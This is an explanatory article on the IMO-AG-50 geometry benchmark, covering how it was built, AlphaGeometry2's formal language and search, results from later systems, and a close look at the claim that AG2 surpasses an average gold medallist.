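# IMO-AG-50: the olympiad geometry benchmark behind AlphaGeometry2's gold-medallist claim

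## What is IMO-AG-50, and how was it built from IMO-AG-30?

IMO-AG-50 is a benchmark for computer programs that prove theorems in plane geometry. Its 50 items come from the 45 geometry problems of the International Mathematical Olympiads of 2000 to 2024. Google DeepMind assembled it to score AlphaGeometry2 (AG2), the successor to its AlphaGeometry program (AG1) of January 2024. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduced both the benchmark and AG2, first as a preprint in February and then in a journal in October. An older set, IMO-AG-30, held only problems that AG1 could take as input. IMO-AG-50 includes every geometry problem from its 25 years, even the six that neither program can take as input. AG2 solved 42 of the 50 items.

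The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students. Contestants get six problems in two sessions of 4.5 hours, and each problem is worth up to seven points, for a maximum of 42 (Google DeepMind, 2024). Markers can give partial credit for an incomplete proof, whereas a program gets either one or zero for each benchmark item. Every contest in the period contributes one or two geometry problems. The usual shorthand gives the year and problem number, so 2008 P1 is the first problem of 2008.

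Contestants read a problem in ordinary language. For the benchmark, someone first has to translate it into a small artificial language that the program can process, a step called formalization. Chervonyi and colleagues give a school exercise as their example: in a triangle with equal sides AB and AC, prove that the angles at B and C are equal. The translation is one line of code with four parts.

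| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `triangle a b c;` | A, B and C are the corners of a triangle |
| `a b = a c` | Sides AB and AC have the same length |
| `?` | The premises end here and the goal follows |
| `eqangle b a b c c b c a` | The angle from line BA to line BC equals the angle from line CB to line CA |

The order of the letters in the last row matters, because the language uses directed angles, which have a sense of rotation.

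A symbolic engine, DDAR, then looks for the proof. It starts from the premises and repeatedly applies a fixed list of geometric rules, storing each new fact, until it can derive nothing more. If the goal is among the stored facts, the engine has a proof. Part of the engine does what contestants call angle chasing and ratio chasing, by writing the known equalities as linear equations and solving them by Gaussian elimination. Taking logarithms makes ratio equalities linear, so AB/CD = EF/GH becomes log AB − log CD = log EF − log GH.

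Often it does not turn up, because the proof needs a point that is not in the problem, called an auxiliary point. In the triangle above, adding the midpoint D of BC is enough, because the triangles ABD and ACD then have three matching sides, so their angles match too. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presented AG1, in which a language model proposes a point and the engine tries again with that point added. The two alternate until the proof is complete or the search reaches its limit.

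### The 30 items of 2024

Trinh and colleagues built IMO-AG-30 because existing olympiad benchmarks left out geometry. Those benchmarks relied on general-purpose proof languages such as Lean, in which olympiad geometry is hard to state. The team instead used a narrower language from earlier graphical geometry software and kept the IMO problems since 2000 that it could express. This gave them 30 problems, the latest from 2022.

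AG1's language builds everything from nine basic statements, called predicates. They cover equal lengths, perpendicular lines, parallel lines, points on one line, points on one circle, equal angles and equal ratios, plus fixed values for an angle or a ratio. Problems must also be constructive: each new point must be the intersection of at most two lines or circles, so that a program can draw the figure one point at a time. *LeanGeo* (Song, Wang et al., 2025) gives the isosceles exercise in this older style, where the segment AB is drawn first and C is then placed anywhere on the circle around A that passes through B.

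Being expressible in this language is a looser notion than it sounds. Sicca, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Newclid*, who rewrote AG1's symbolic engine, went through the five items that AG1 had failed to solve. One of them, 2021 P3, concerns a point D inside a triangle, and AG1's language has no way to state "inside". If D lies outside, all the translated premises can still hold while the conclusion is false. AG1 does draw a figure with coordinates and check the goal numerically before it starts, so it works from a figure in which the theorem is true, but nothing in the symbolic premises separates the good case from the bad one. Sicca and colleagues found a similar gap in 2008 P6, where the language cannot single out the right pair of common tangents to two circles. Both count as covered in IMO-AG-30. (AG2 later solved both, with a language that records some facts about orientation.)

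Sources disagree on how many contest problems the 30 items come from. Sicca and colleagues count 27, with three of them split in two. But the item list on their own project's documentation page, LMCRC's *imo_ag_30*, has 28, and only 2002 P2 and 2008 P1 appear twice.

The same page lists 2005 P1, 2007 P2 and 2013 P3 as missing from IMO-AG-30, although they seem to fit the language. LMCRC guesses that they are overdetermined, meaning they put more conditions on the figure than a point-by-point construction can meet. All three are in IMO-AG-50.

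### What AG2's language added

Chervonyi and colleagues extended AG1's language in several ways. They added two predicates for problems that require finding the angle between two lines or the ratio of two lengths. AG1's language could not express 2009 P4, where the task is to find an angle, because every goal had to be a complete statement.

Three more predicates express linear equations. One of them has the form

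t₁·A₁B₁ + t₂·A₂B₂ + … + tₙ·AₙBₙ = 0,

where each AᵢBᵢ is the length of a segment and the t's are fixed numbers. With it one can write down 2021 P4, whose goal is that two sums of four lengths are equal. Another does the same for logarithms of lengths, and so handles products and ratios. The last works on the directions of lines. The goal of 2024 P4 is that the angles KIL and YPX add up to 180 degrees. AG1 could equate two angles but had no means of adding them. In the new language each angle is the difference between two line directions, and the goal becomes one equation in four directions.

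In locus problems, a point X moves along a line or circle while another point stays on a fixed circle or some line always passes through a fixed point. AG2's language has 11 statements of this sort, which reuse the old predicates with an asterisk for whatever stays fixed and the name of the moving point at the end. The language also has predicates for facts that the program reads off the figure, such as two triangles having the same orientation or one segment being shorter than another.

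The remaining change lifts the limit of two conditions per point. The paper's example is a triangle ABC with incenter I (the point where the three angle bisectors meet) such that IA = 2IB. Two bisectors already fix I, so IA = 2IB is a third condition, and it will be false for a triangle drawn at random. If r is the radius of the inscribed circle, then IA = r/sin(A/2) and IB = r/sin(B/2), so the condition amounts to sin(B/2) = 2 sin(A/2). This restricts the triangle itself, which a step-by-step construction has already drawn before it reaches I. The same difficulty arises in an actual olympiad problem, 2013 P3, where the center of the circle through three points on a triangle's sides is assumed to lie on the circle through the triangle's corners.

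AG2 needs a figure for these problems too, so the team wrote a program that searches for one numerically. It places the points roughly, turns each condition into a quantity that should be zero, and moves all the coordinates at once to reduce the sum of their squares. Penalty terms keep distinct points apart and push the figure towards the required order and orientation. The program runs this from ten starting positions in parallel, discards the poor results and finishes with a more exact equation solver. If that fails, it starts again. It found figures within an hour for 43 of the 44 items that AG2's language can express.

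Together the changes raised coverage, the share of items that the language can express, from 66% to 88%, or from 33 to 44 of the 50 items. Coverage is only an upper limit on how many items a program can prove, since it may fail to prove an item that the language can express.

### From 45 problems to 50 items

*Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lists all 50 items. Comparing this list with the one for IMO-AG-30 shows where each item comes from.

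| Origin | Contest problems | Items |
|---|---|---|
| One item in both sets | 2000 P1, 2000 P6, 2004 P1, 2005 P5, 2007 P4, 2008 P6, 2009 P2, 2010 P2, 2010 P4, 2011 P6, 2012 P1, 2012 P5, 2013 P4, 2014 P4, 2015 P3, 2015 P4, 2016 P1, 2017 P4, 2018 P1, 2019 P2, 2019 P6, 2020 P1, 2021 P3, 2022 P4 | 24 |
| Two items in both sets | 2002 P2, 2008 P1 | 4 |
| One item in IMO-AG-30, two in IMO-AG-50 | 2003 P4, 2004 P5 | 4 |
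| New, one item | 2001 P5, 2005 P1, 2007 P2, 2013 P3, 2014 P3, 2018 P6, 2021 P4, 2023 P2, 2023 P6, 2024 P4 | 10 |
| New, two items | 2009 P4 | 2 |
| New, not expressible in AG2's language | 2001 P1, 2002 P6, 2003 P3, 2006 P1, 2006 P6, 2020 P6 | 6 |

So five contest problems each count as two. Chervonyi and colleagues attribute the splits only to "the specifics of our formalization", but likely reasons can be inferred from the problems. 2008 P1 asks for a proof that six points lie on one circle. As Sicca and colleagues reconstruct it, the predicate for points on a circle normally takes four, so the translators set two goals with four points each. A human still has to notice that applying the two goals to each pair of sides in turn proves the result for all six points. The split was also avoidable, since the predicate accepts a longer list of points. 2002 P2 asks for a proof that a point is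 the incenter of a triangle, which takes two statements about bisectors.

2003 P4 and 2004 P5 are "if and only if" problems, so their two items are presumably the two directions of the proof. IMO-AG-30 had a single item for each, so it probably tested only half of what contestants had to prove. 2009 P4 was probably split because the angle has two possible values, 60 and 90 degrees. A split problem counts twice as much as an unsplit one, which affects the comparison with human contestants.

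The list also explains why Trinh and colleagues put the coverage of AG1's language at 75%, while Chervonyi and colleagues later put it at 66%. The two percentages have different denominators. Trinh and colleagues describe their 75% in one passage as a share of all "non-combinatorial" geometry problems and in another as a share of all IMO geometry problems, and 30 items at 75% imply a total of about 40. The 66% is a share of 50. Subtracting the three items from 2023 and 2024, the three extra halves that IMO-AG-30 lacks, and the three problems about an arbitrary number of objects reduces the 50 to 41, which is close to the earlier total and would put the coverage at 73%.

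### The six items that AG2 cannot read

The six inexpressible problems stay in the denominator. AG2 therefore could not have scored more than 44 out of 50, however good its search.

2001 P1 concerns an acute triangle ABC in which the angle at C is at least 30 degrees larger than the angle at B. O is the center of the circle through the triangle's corners, and P is the foot of the perpendicular from A to BC. The task is to prove that the angle at A and the angle COP add up to less than 90 degrees. The premise about B and C and the conclusion are both inequalities, and AG2's engine has no rules for reasoning with inequalities. Song and colleagues proved the result in Lean using trigonometric theorems from Lean's general library, and they remark that most formal systems for geometry would struggle even to state the problem.

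2006 P1 also asks for an inequality, in this case between two distances. Three others involve an arbitrary number of objects, which a language that names each point individually cannot express: circles in 2002 P6, sides of a polygon in 2006 P6, and points in 2020 P6.

Chervonyi and colleagues give two descriptions of the excluded problems, and neither fits the six well. Where they introduce the language, they write that the missing 12% involve three-dimensional geometry, inequalities, non-linear equations and an arbitrary number of points. In their results they mention only inequalities and a variable number of points. All six problems are set in the plane, so none involves three-dimensional geometry. One of them, 2003 P3, contains neither an inequality nor a variable number of points. It gives a hexagon in which the distance between the midpoints of opposite sides is always √3/2 times the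 sum of those sides, and asks for a proof that all the angles are equal. The usual proofs use an inequality, which may be why Chervonyi and colleagues classed it as an inequality problem.

Chervonyi and colleagues do not say how they decided that exactly 45 problems were geometry. The IMO's official shortlists, from which each year's problems come, have a geometry category with its own numbering; 2011 P6, for example, was G8. The team uses these labels for a second test set of hard problems that never reached the contest, but does not state that it used them to choose the 45. Song and colleagues also tried to collect every IMO geometry problem since 2000, for a benchmark in Lean, and ended up with 43.

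## What have AlphaGeometry2 and later systems scored?

Two later systems did slightly better than AG2's 42 out of 50. ByteDance's Seed-Geometry solved 43 in July 2025, and InternGeometry, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, solved 44 in December 2025. As of December 2026, 44 appears to be the highest published score.

### How AG2 attempts an item

Like AG1, AG2 alternates between its symbolic engine and a language model. The engine alone solves 16 of the 50 items.

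The language model builds on Google's Gemini. The team trained it on about 300 million theorems, generated by drawing random figures and using the engine to deduce what was true in them. AG1's model received only the problem, but AG2's also receives three lists of facts: those the engine can derive from the premises, those it could derive if the goal were true, and those that hold in the figure but that it cannot derive either way.

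In 2024 P4, for example, I is the incenter of triangle ABC, K and L are the midpoints of AC and AB, and the statement to prove involves angle KIL. Chervonyi and colleagues note that angles between midpoints and an incenter are awkward, and that a human contestant would typically use trigonometry or complex numbers. AG2 added one point, E, on line BI so that angle AEB is a right angle. E creates two pairs of similar triangles, which let the engine finish the proof by chasing angles and ratios.

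When one point is not enough, AG2 searches a tree of further attempts using beam search. At each level, it keeps a fixed number of the most promising attempts and extends only those. The best setting for a single tree kept 128 attempts per level, took 32 proposals for each and went four levels deep, which requires up to 16,384 runs of the engine per item.

The full version of AG2 runs several search trees in parallel, with different settings and language models. In some trees the model adds one point at a time, and in others it may add several at once. Some trees are narrow and ten levels deep, while others keep 512 attempts per level but stop after four levels. Even when an attempt fails, the engine will have proved some facts. AG2 discards the facts that depend on the added points and stores the rest, which concern only the original problem, in a database that all the trees share. All the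 trees stop as soon as one reaches the goal.

A search of this size needs a fast engine. On 25 IMO problems that the engine cannot solve alone, AG1's version took about 1,180 seconds to derive everything it could, while AG2's took 3.4 seconds.

The new engine can also handle two names for the same point, which AG1's could not. Suppose the task is to prove that X, the intersection of lines a and b, lies on a certain circle. The language model can propose a point X′ where line a meets the circle. The engine then tries to prove that X′ lies on b, which may be much easier because points on a circle form many equal angles. If it succeeds, X′ is also the intersection of a and b, so X and X′ are the same point and X lies on the circle.

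### AG2's results

Chervonyi and colleagues report scores on both sets.

| System | IMO-AG-50 | IMO-AG-30 |
|---|---|---|
| AG1, engine alone | 14 | 14 |
| AG2, engine alone | 16 | 15 |
| AG1 | 27 | 25 |
| AG2, one search tree | 38 | 28 |
| TongGeometry | no score | 30 |
| AG2, several search trees | 42 | 30 |

TongGeometry also combines language models with a symbolic engine. Chi Zhang and colleagues described it in a December 2024 preprint, and it appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026. One of its models proposes auxiliary points, and a second estimates how far each attempt is from a proof. TongGeometry solved all 30 problems in IMO-AG-30, and 28 without the second model. AG2 also solved all 30, so only the larger IMO-AG-50 can still separate the strongest systems.

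On its own, AlphaGeometry2's engine solves only two more IMO-AG-50 problems than its predecessor. The team had aimed to make it faster while keeping its logical strength roughly the same, so most of AlphaGeometry2's gain must come from the auxiliary points and the search.

AG2 solves far fewer items without tree search. Of the 42 items it solved with search, 26 need auxiliary points, and the engine solves the other 16 alone. Without a tree, AG2 solved 2 of the 26 when the model gave only its most likely answer (greedy decoding), and 9 when it drew 32 random samples per item. The totals are therefore 18 and 25, compared with 38 for one tree and 42 for several. With less randomness in the sampling, the model kept proposing the same points, and with more it made too many syntax errors.

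The model needed little training to be useful. After 250 training steps, one model with one tree solved 27 of the 50 items, as many as the full AG1 system. At 256 examples per step, that is 64,000 examples, or about 0.02% of the training set. The engine accounts for 16 of the 27, so the model added 11. Roughly predicting which points are worth trying seems to be enough for many items, provided that the search tries many points.

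The team also trained a model on the same data translated into English, fine-tuned another already trained on mathematics, and gave a third the figure as an image. None solved more problems on its own. But the fine-tuned model and the one given images generated somewhat different points from the other models, so adding them to the parallel searches raised the overall score.

### Where the rise from 54% to 84% came from

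AG2 solved 15 more items than AG1, partly because its language can express more of them. AG1 solved 27 of the 33 items its language could express (82%), and AG2 solved 42 of 44 (95%). At AG1's success rate, AG2 would have solved about 36 of those 44 items.

AG2 failed only two of the items it could express, 2018 P6 and 2023 P6, and AG1's language almost certainly covered neither. 2018 P6 is missing from IMO-AG-30, and 2023 P6 has a condition on the sum of three angles, which AG1's language could not express. AG2 therefore solved all 33 of the items that AG1 could express, six more than AG1 did. Its other nine solutions were among the 11 items that only AG2's language can express. By this count, 18 points of AG2's 30-percentage-point lead over AG1 came from items that AG1 could not take as input, and 12 came from better solving of the rest. This split slightly overstates the language's contribution,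 since AG2 still had to prove the nine new items, and AG1's weaker search might have failed on some of them.

### Why AG2 failed on 2018 P6 and 2023 P6

Chervonyi and colleagues attribute both failures to techniques the engine lacks, naming inversion, projective geometry and the radical axis. Inversion is a transformation that swaps the inside and outside of a circle and can turn circles into straight lines. Projective geometry studies properties that survive a change of perspective. The radical axis of two circles is a line, and from any point on it outside the circles, the tangents to both are equally long.

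A proof without these techniques may exist, but it would be longer and need more auxiliary points, so the search is less likely to find it in the time available. InternGeometry later found such a proof for 2018 P6. According to Zhao and colleagues, most human solvers used inversion, trigonometry or complex numbers, whereas InternGeometry used angle chasing and basic theorems. It constructed two points, T and K, that are isogonal conjugates in the given quadrilateral, meaning that at each corner the angle between one side and the line to T equals the angle between the other side and the line to K. It then reflected T in all four sides. However, the team had added some theorems to InternGeometry's engine, including the power of a point, which is used to define the radical axis.

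### Seed-Geometry

Chen, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Seed-Prover*, presented Seed-Geometry together with a separate system for proofs in Lean. Seed-Geometry is a redesign of TongGeometry. It builds figures by ruler and compass, with shortcuts for some common but lengthy constructions, and a new engine in C++ runs about 100 times faster than TongGeometry's. The team used statistics from more than 20 years of olympiad problems to generate 230 million training problems. (AG2's team started from random figures to avoid any influence from human-made problems.)

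Seed-Geometry's language model proposes points from the figure alone, without being given the goal, and the engine checks whether the goal now follows. The team also trained a second model to estimate the distance to a proof, as in TongGeometry, but dropped it because its errors could hurt performance in a large search.

### InternGeometry

Unlike the other systems, InternGeometry is an agent built on a general reasoning model. The model has 32 billion parameters, about ten times as many as AG2's 3.3 billion. At each step it reasons in ordinary language, then either adds a point or proposes an intermediate claim. The engine checks the step and returns the result. One attempt can run to 200 steps, with a running summary of what has and hasn't worked.

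Zhao and colleagues found that the score depends heavily on these long attempts. When the model could add points but not propose claims, it solved 35 problems instead of 44. Without the summaries, it solved 20.

The team trained InternGeometry on about 13,000 examples. It first learned from 7,000 existing problems with solutions, after which it solved 22 of the benchmark's 50 problems. It then practiced on 6,000 generated problems, which the training program made harder when the model succeeded more than half the time and easier when it did not. When trained on the same problems without this adjustment, the model scored 38.

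Zhao and colleagues point out that 13,000 examples is 0.004% of what AG2 used, but this comparison exaggerates the difference. InternGeometry's examples are much longer, and its training comes to about 0.2% of the largest amount reported for AG2 when measured in tokens (the word fragments that a model processes). The 13,000 examples also leave out the earlier training of the model InternGeometry started from, which could already reason about mathematics.

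InternGeometry had up to 256 attempts per item, and one success was enough. The engine checks each proof, so the repeated attempts do not make the proofs less reliable, but they do require a lot of computation. An average attempt produced 89,600 tokens, so 256 attempts come to about 23 million tokens per item. Zhao and colleagues estimate that AG2 takes more search steps in total, though each step needs less computation. The total computation AG2 used is not public, so it is unclear which system uses more per item.

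The preprint dates from December 2025. The conference version, *Achieving Olympia-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2026), appeared at ICLR, a major machine learning conference, and gives the same score.

### Which items each system solved

Zhao and colleagues' item-by-item results show that the three systems agree on 45 of the 50 items. All three solve 40, and none solves 2001 P1, 2002 P6, 2003 P3, 2006 P6 or 2020 P6.

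| Item | AG2 | Seed-Geometry | InternGeometry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 P5 | solved | – | solved |
| 2006 P1 | – | solved | – |
| 2009 P4, second item | solved | – | solved |
| 2018 P6 | – | solved | solved |
| 2023 P6 | – | solved | solved |
| Total out of 50 | 42 | 43 | 44 |

InternGeometry solves every item that AG2 does, plus the two that AG2 could express but not prove. Seed-Geometry solves three items that AG2 does not and misses two that AG2 solves, for a net lead of one. Those two both require finding the size of an angle, and Chen and colleagues suggest that AG2's algebra is better suited to such calculations. Together the three systems solve 45 items.

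Chen and colleagues also report results with each contest problem counted whole rather than split in two. Seed-Geometry then gets no credit for 2009 P4, because it solved only half of it. On this count, AG2 solves 37 of the 45 problems, Seed-Geometry 38 and InternGeometry 39. The order stays the same, but a one-problem gap is too small to show that one system is better at geometry than another, especially when the systems also differ in computing budget.

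### Different formal statements

Seed-Geometry's success on 2006 P1 is odd, because it is one of the six items that AG2's language cannot express. The problem gives a triangle ABC with incenter I and a point P inside the triangle satisfying an angle condition. The task is to prove that AP is at least as long as AI, with equality only when P is I. Chen and colleagues do not explain how their system handles the inequality. It may have proved only that the angle condition puts P on the circle through B, C and I, and that the center of this circle lies on the line AI. The inequality follows from these two facts in one more line, which a human could supply.

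AG2 has no formal statement of 2006 P1, so Seed-Geometry cannot have worked from one. Each team wrote its own translations for its own engine, and AG2's team published only 27 of its translated problems. InternGeometry's engine extends the one by Sicca and colleagues, and Seed-Geometry uses its ruler-and-compass language. Another system, from *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025), uses the language of the drawing program GeoGebra. The teams share only a list of contest problems and a rule for counting them. A translation can make a problem easier, for instance by stating a condition in the form the engine needs, so some of the differences between scores may come from the translations.

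A translation can also be wrong without anyone noticing. *MechGeo* (Shen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to translate 43 past IMO geometry problems into Lean. All 43 translations passed Lean's automatic syntax and type checks. The paper's system then proved 29 of them and found counterexamples to the other 14, usually because the translation had left out a condition that a human reader takes for granted. In 2007 P2, for example, the translation allowed a "parallelogram" with all four corners on one line. After experts repaired the 14 statements, the system proved those too.

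Shen and colleagues use neither IMO-AG-50's problem list nor its counting rule, so their result is not a score on that benchmark. Their 43 problems are probably the ones that Song and colleagues collected for their Lean benchmark, since Shen and colleagues took other problems from it too. Song and colleagues' collection includes 2001 P1, one of the five problems that AG2, Seed-Geometry and InternGeometry all failed to solve.

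## Does 42 out of 50 beat an average gold medallist?

By the published figures, AG2's 42 beats the average IMO gold medallist by 1.1 items. Chervonyi and colleagues put that average at 40.9 on IMO-AG-50. A lead that small depends on how one counts the problems, and AG2 and the contestants worked under very different conditions.

### The claim and the press coverage

Chervonyi and colleagues write that AG2 solves 42 of the 50 items, "thus surpassing an average gold medallist for the first time". The claim covers only geometry, one of the IMO's four subjects, and the comparison is with an average gold medallist, not with the best contestants. In an appendix they go further, writing that AlphaGeometry can "surpass the performance of top human experts", but they give no figures for top contestants. Some top contestants' scores cannot be beaten. Scientific American reported in 2024 that the winner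 that year had a perfect score on all six problems.

News reports mostly got AG2's score right but were less precise about the gold medallists. Scientific American's *Google’s AI Can Beat the Smartest High Schoolers in Math*, a reprint of a *Nature* news story from February 2025, refers to the average gold medallist in its text but not in its headline. Live Science's *'Math Olympics' has a new contender* reported that average gold medallists "solved 81.8% of Olympiad problems". That percentage is 40.9 out of 50, an average of contest marks on geometry problems rather than a count of problems solved. InfoQ's *Google DeepMind’s AlphaGeometry2 AI Achieves Gold-Medal Math Olympiad Performance* (2025) gave the medallists' figure as about 41. The Decoder's *AlphaGeometry2* gave it as around 40, which nearly doubles AG2's lead. None of the four articles mentions that the human figure includes partial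 credit.

Researchers have reused the claim too. The survey *AI for Mathematics* (2026) credits AG2 with "gold-medalist performance" without further comment, and Zhao and colleagues measure their own system against 40.9 as the human standard.

### Where the averages come from

| Average medallist | IMO-AG-30 | IMO-AG-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Bronze | 19.3 | 27.1 |
| Silver | 22.9 | 33.9 |
| Gold | 25.9 | 40.9 |

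When Trinh and colleagues published the first set in 2024, they divided each contestant's mark on a problem by seven to match the programs' scores of 0 or 1, so a mark of 4 counts as 0.57 of a problem. They called this "only an approximate comparison", noting that people work from problems in ordinary language, while programs work from narrow translations of them.

Chervonyi and colleagues list averages for both sets but do not explain how they calculated them. Their figures for IMO-AG-30 are the same as in 2024, so they probably applied the same method to the larger set. They also do not explain how they scored contestants on the five problems that count as two items each. The IMO records one mark per problem, with no separate marks for the two halves. The simplest solution is to use that mark for both items, so a contestant with 5 out of 7 on 2008 P1 gets 0.71 on each.

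Another possibility is that the team averaged over the 45 whole problems. AG2's matching score would then be 37, almost four below the gold average. But this seems unlikely, because it would mean that gold medallists averaged 6.4 out of 7 on geometry. If the figure is out of 50, they averaged 5.7, which fits better with the marks that win gold. In 2024 the cutoff was 29 out of 42, or 4.8 per problem. (AG2 and AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for the other subjects, together fell one point short of it, as *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) recounts.)

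The average gold medallist is also a composite. About 8% of contestants win gold each year, according to Luong and Lockhart (2025) of Google DeepMind, but each contest includes only one or two of the benchmark's 45 geometry problems, and nobody sat all of them. Medals also depend on the total score over all six problems, so a gold medallist need not be good at geometry. In 2024, a contestant could have scored zero on the only geometry problem and still won gold.

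An average also doesn't show how AG2 would have compared with the contestants each year. In Zhao and colleagues' list of results, AG2 solves every geometry problem from 18 of the 25 contests. If its proofs earned full marks, no contestant could have beaten it on geometry in those years. In 2006 it solves neither problem, so anyone with a single point on either would have beaten it. In the other six years it solves one of the two problems.

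### How small the lead is

Chervonyi and colleagues do not make the three calculations that follow, which are new here but use only published results.

AlphaGeometry2's score of 42 is 1.1 items above the gold-medallist average of 40.9, or 2.2% of the benchmark. In contest marks, that is 7.7 points over 50 items, about 0.15 points per item. If AlphaGeometry2 had missed both halves of any one of the five split problems, it would have scored 40, below the gold average. It solves 38 with a single search tree, so its lead also depends on running several trees at once.

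The second calculation counts whole contest problems. AG2 solves both halves of all five split problems, so its score becomes 37 out of 45, or 82.2%, instead of 84%.

The gold average changes too. If people's marks counted twice on split problems, merging the halves costs the medallists only what they actually scored on those five. Let S be the sum of their average scores on the five problems, each between 0 and 1. Their average over whole problems is then 40.9 − S, and AG2 is ahead only if

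37 > 40.9 − S, or S > 3.9.

This requires gold medallists to have averaged at least about 5.5 out of 7 on the split problems. They probably did, since 2003 P4, 2008 P1 and 2009 P4 each opened a session, and the first problem is usually the easiest. If they averaged 6.5, AG2's lead is 0.7 of a problem. It can reach 1.1 only if every gold medallist had full marks on all five. So the double counting made AG2's lead somewhat larger but probably did not create it.

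### The older 30 items and the 20 added ones

The third calculation separates IMO-AG-30 from the rest of the benchmark. If IMO-AG-50 contains every item in IMO-AG-30, subtracting the IMO-AG-30 scores from the IMO-AG-50 scores gives the results on the 20 added items.

| | Older 30 items | Added 20 items | All 50 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG2 | 30 | 12 | 42 |
| Average gold medallist | 25.9 | 15.0 | 40.9 |
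| Average silver medallist | 22.9 | 11.0 | 33.9 |
| Average bronze medallist | 19.3 | 7.8 | 27.1 |

AG2 scores 4.1 items above the gold average on the older set and 3.0 below it on the added items, where it is close to the silver average. Its overall lead therefore comes entirely from the older set, the 30 problems that Trinh and colleagues selected because the first AlphaGeometry could take them as input.

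AG2's shortfall on the 20 added items is at least partly due to its language, which cannot express six of them. AG2 solved 12 of the other 14. A perfect contestant would beat it by only two items on those 14, so at least one item of the 3.0-item gap must come from the six.

The assumption behind the subtraction holds for 28 of the 30 older items. The other two are 2003 P4 and 2004 P5, which only IMO-AG-50 splits in two. If each old item matches one of its two new ones, the assumption holds for these too, and the 20 added items include the other half of each problem.

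AG2's score of 12 does not depend on this, because all eight of its failures are on problems that IMO-AG-30 lacks. The human figures could change, but not enough to reverse the result against gold. Without the two second halves, AG2 scores 10 out of 18, while the gold average falls by at most two items and is still at least 13.0. The comparison with silver is less secure, since AG2's original lead is only one item.

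This is relevant to a dispute about who reached gold level first. In *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) combined AG1 with an older algebraic method and solved 27 of the 30 problems in IMO-AG-30. They called the combination "the first AI method which outperforms an IMO gold medalist". Chervonyi and colleagues reply in a footnote that this result was on a subset of IMO problems.

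The reply is correct, and the choice of problems matters a great deal. AG1 scored 25 on the older set, close to the gold average of 25.9, but its 27 on the full set is just below the bronze average. Sinha and colleagues scored 27 on the older set, before the full set existed. That put them 1.1 problems above the gold average, the same lead AG2 has on the full set. AG2 is ahead of gold there only because of its results on the older subset.

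### Conditions that favor the contestants

Partial credit mostly raises the human scores. A contestant who gets halfway through a proof may earn three points out of seven, which counts as 0.43 of an item, while AG2 gets nothing for a partial solution. Partial credit can also lower the human scores slightly, because a proof with a small slip may earn six points and count as 0.86. Counting only perfect marks as solved would lower the human averages, but the published figures do not show by how much.

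AG2 would benefit from leaving out the six items that its language cannot express. It would score 42 out of 44, and the gold average on those 44 items must be between 34.9 and 40.9, depending on how medallists did on the six, so AG2 would lead by between 1.1 and 7.1 items. But contestants cannot drop problems they have no method for, and the claim is about all IMO geometry, so it is reasonable to keep the six in.

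### Conditions that favor AG2

AG2's largest quantified advantage over contestants is that people translated the problems for it. Chervonyi and colleagues call the need for this a major weakness. They point out that translation often means restating a problem in another form or resolving an ambiguity, which takes mathematical knowledge and some problem-solving skill. Contestants have to do this themselves.

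The team also tried to automate the step. They translated several dozen geometry problems by hand and gave them as examples to the general-purpose Gemini model. Gemini translated each new problem five times, and a further request asked it to combine the five versions into one. This worked for 33 of the 44 items that AG2's language can express, with almost no mistakes on the easier problems. (The February 2025 preprint had a lower count, 30 out of 39, which InfoQ quoted from a reader's post.)

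Chervonyi and colleagues do not report how many of the 33 problems AG2 then solved. Even if it solved all of them, a fully automatic system would have scored 33 out of 50, slightly below the silver average of 33.9. So AG2 needed its human translators to reach the gold-level result.

The automated version of AG2, which translates problems itself, has since solved the IMO 2025 geometry problem from its ordinary wording in 20 seconds. At the same contest, Google's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model, both working entirely in ordinary language, each earned full marks on five of the six problems. One can compare these marks directly with that year's gold cutoff, without using an estimated average.

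Computing power and time also favor AG2. It ran several copies of each language model on Google's specialized chips, while a shared pool of other machines ran the symbolic engine. When AG2 solved a problem, the machines working on it moved to the unsolved ones. Chervonyi and colleagues do not give the number of machines or any time limit for the benchmark. Trinh and colleagues calculated how much parallel hardware AG1 would need to finish within contest limits of 4.5 and 1.5 hours.

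The time limit may matter little on problems that AG2 solves quickly. It solved 2024 P4 within 30 seconds, and Joseph Myers, who chaired that year's problem selection committee, gave the proof all seven points. But most of the other problems, including the hardest ones AG2 solved, have no published solving times.

Contestants may not use calculators and must divide 4.5 hours among three problems, usually only one of which is geometry. A low mark on a hard geometry problem can mean that the contestant could not solve it or that they spent too much of their time on algebra or number theory, and the medallists' averages do not distinguish between these causes.

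## How much does the score show about a system's ability in geometry?

AG2 solved 42 of the 50 problems, but its developers could study them in advance. Chervonyi and colleagues name the solve rate on IMO geometry problems as their main measure of success. They tried different search settings on the 50 problems, and a single search tree solved between about 19 and 38 of them, depending on the settings. They also used the problems to compare ways of training the language model, and added predicates to the formal language so that it could express more of them. Researchers usually keep a test set apart until the final measurement, because otherwise they may fit the system to the test.

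The search settings are probably a small part of the problem. The single-tree score rises with the size of the search and then levels off at 38, so the team did not just pick one lucky setting. The formal language is a bigger concern because its extensions may help less with problems from other sources.

### What the training data rules out

DeepMind's main defence is that AG2 learned from theorems about random figures and never from human-made problems. Chervonyi and colleagues write that this "eliminates the risk of data contamination", which is the leaking of test problems or their solutions into the training data. The defence holds for the models that saw only these theorems. But one model in the full system started as a Gemini model already trained on public mathematics datasets, which could well include solutions to old IMO problems.

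That model seems to have gained little from its head start, since on its own it solved no more of the 50 items than the others. A remembered solution could only suggest which points to add, because the engine still has to derive the proof. Memorized answers are therefore unlikely to explain the score. But even with random training data, the system could still have been tuned to the benchmark, because people chose the predicates and the search settings.

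### Results on problems outside the 50

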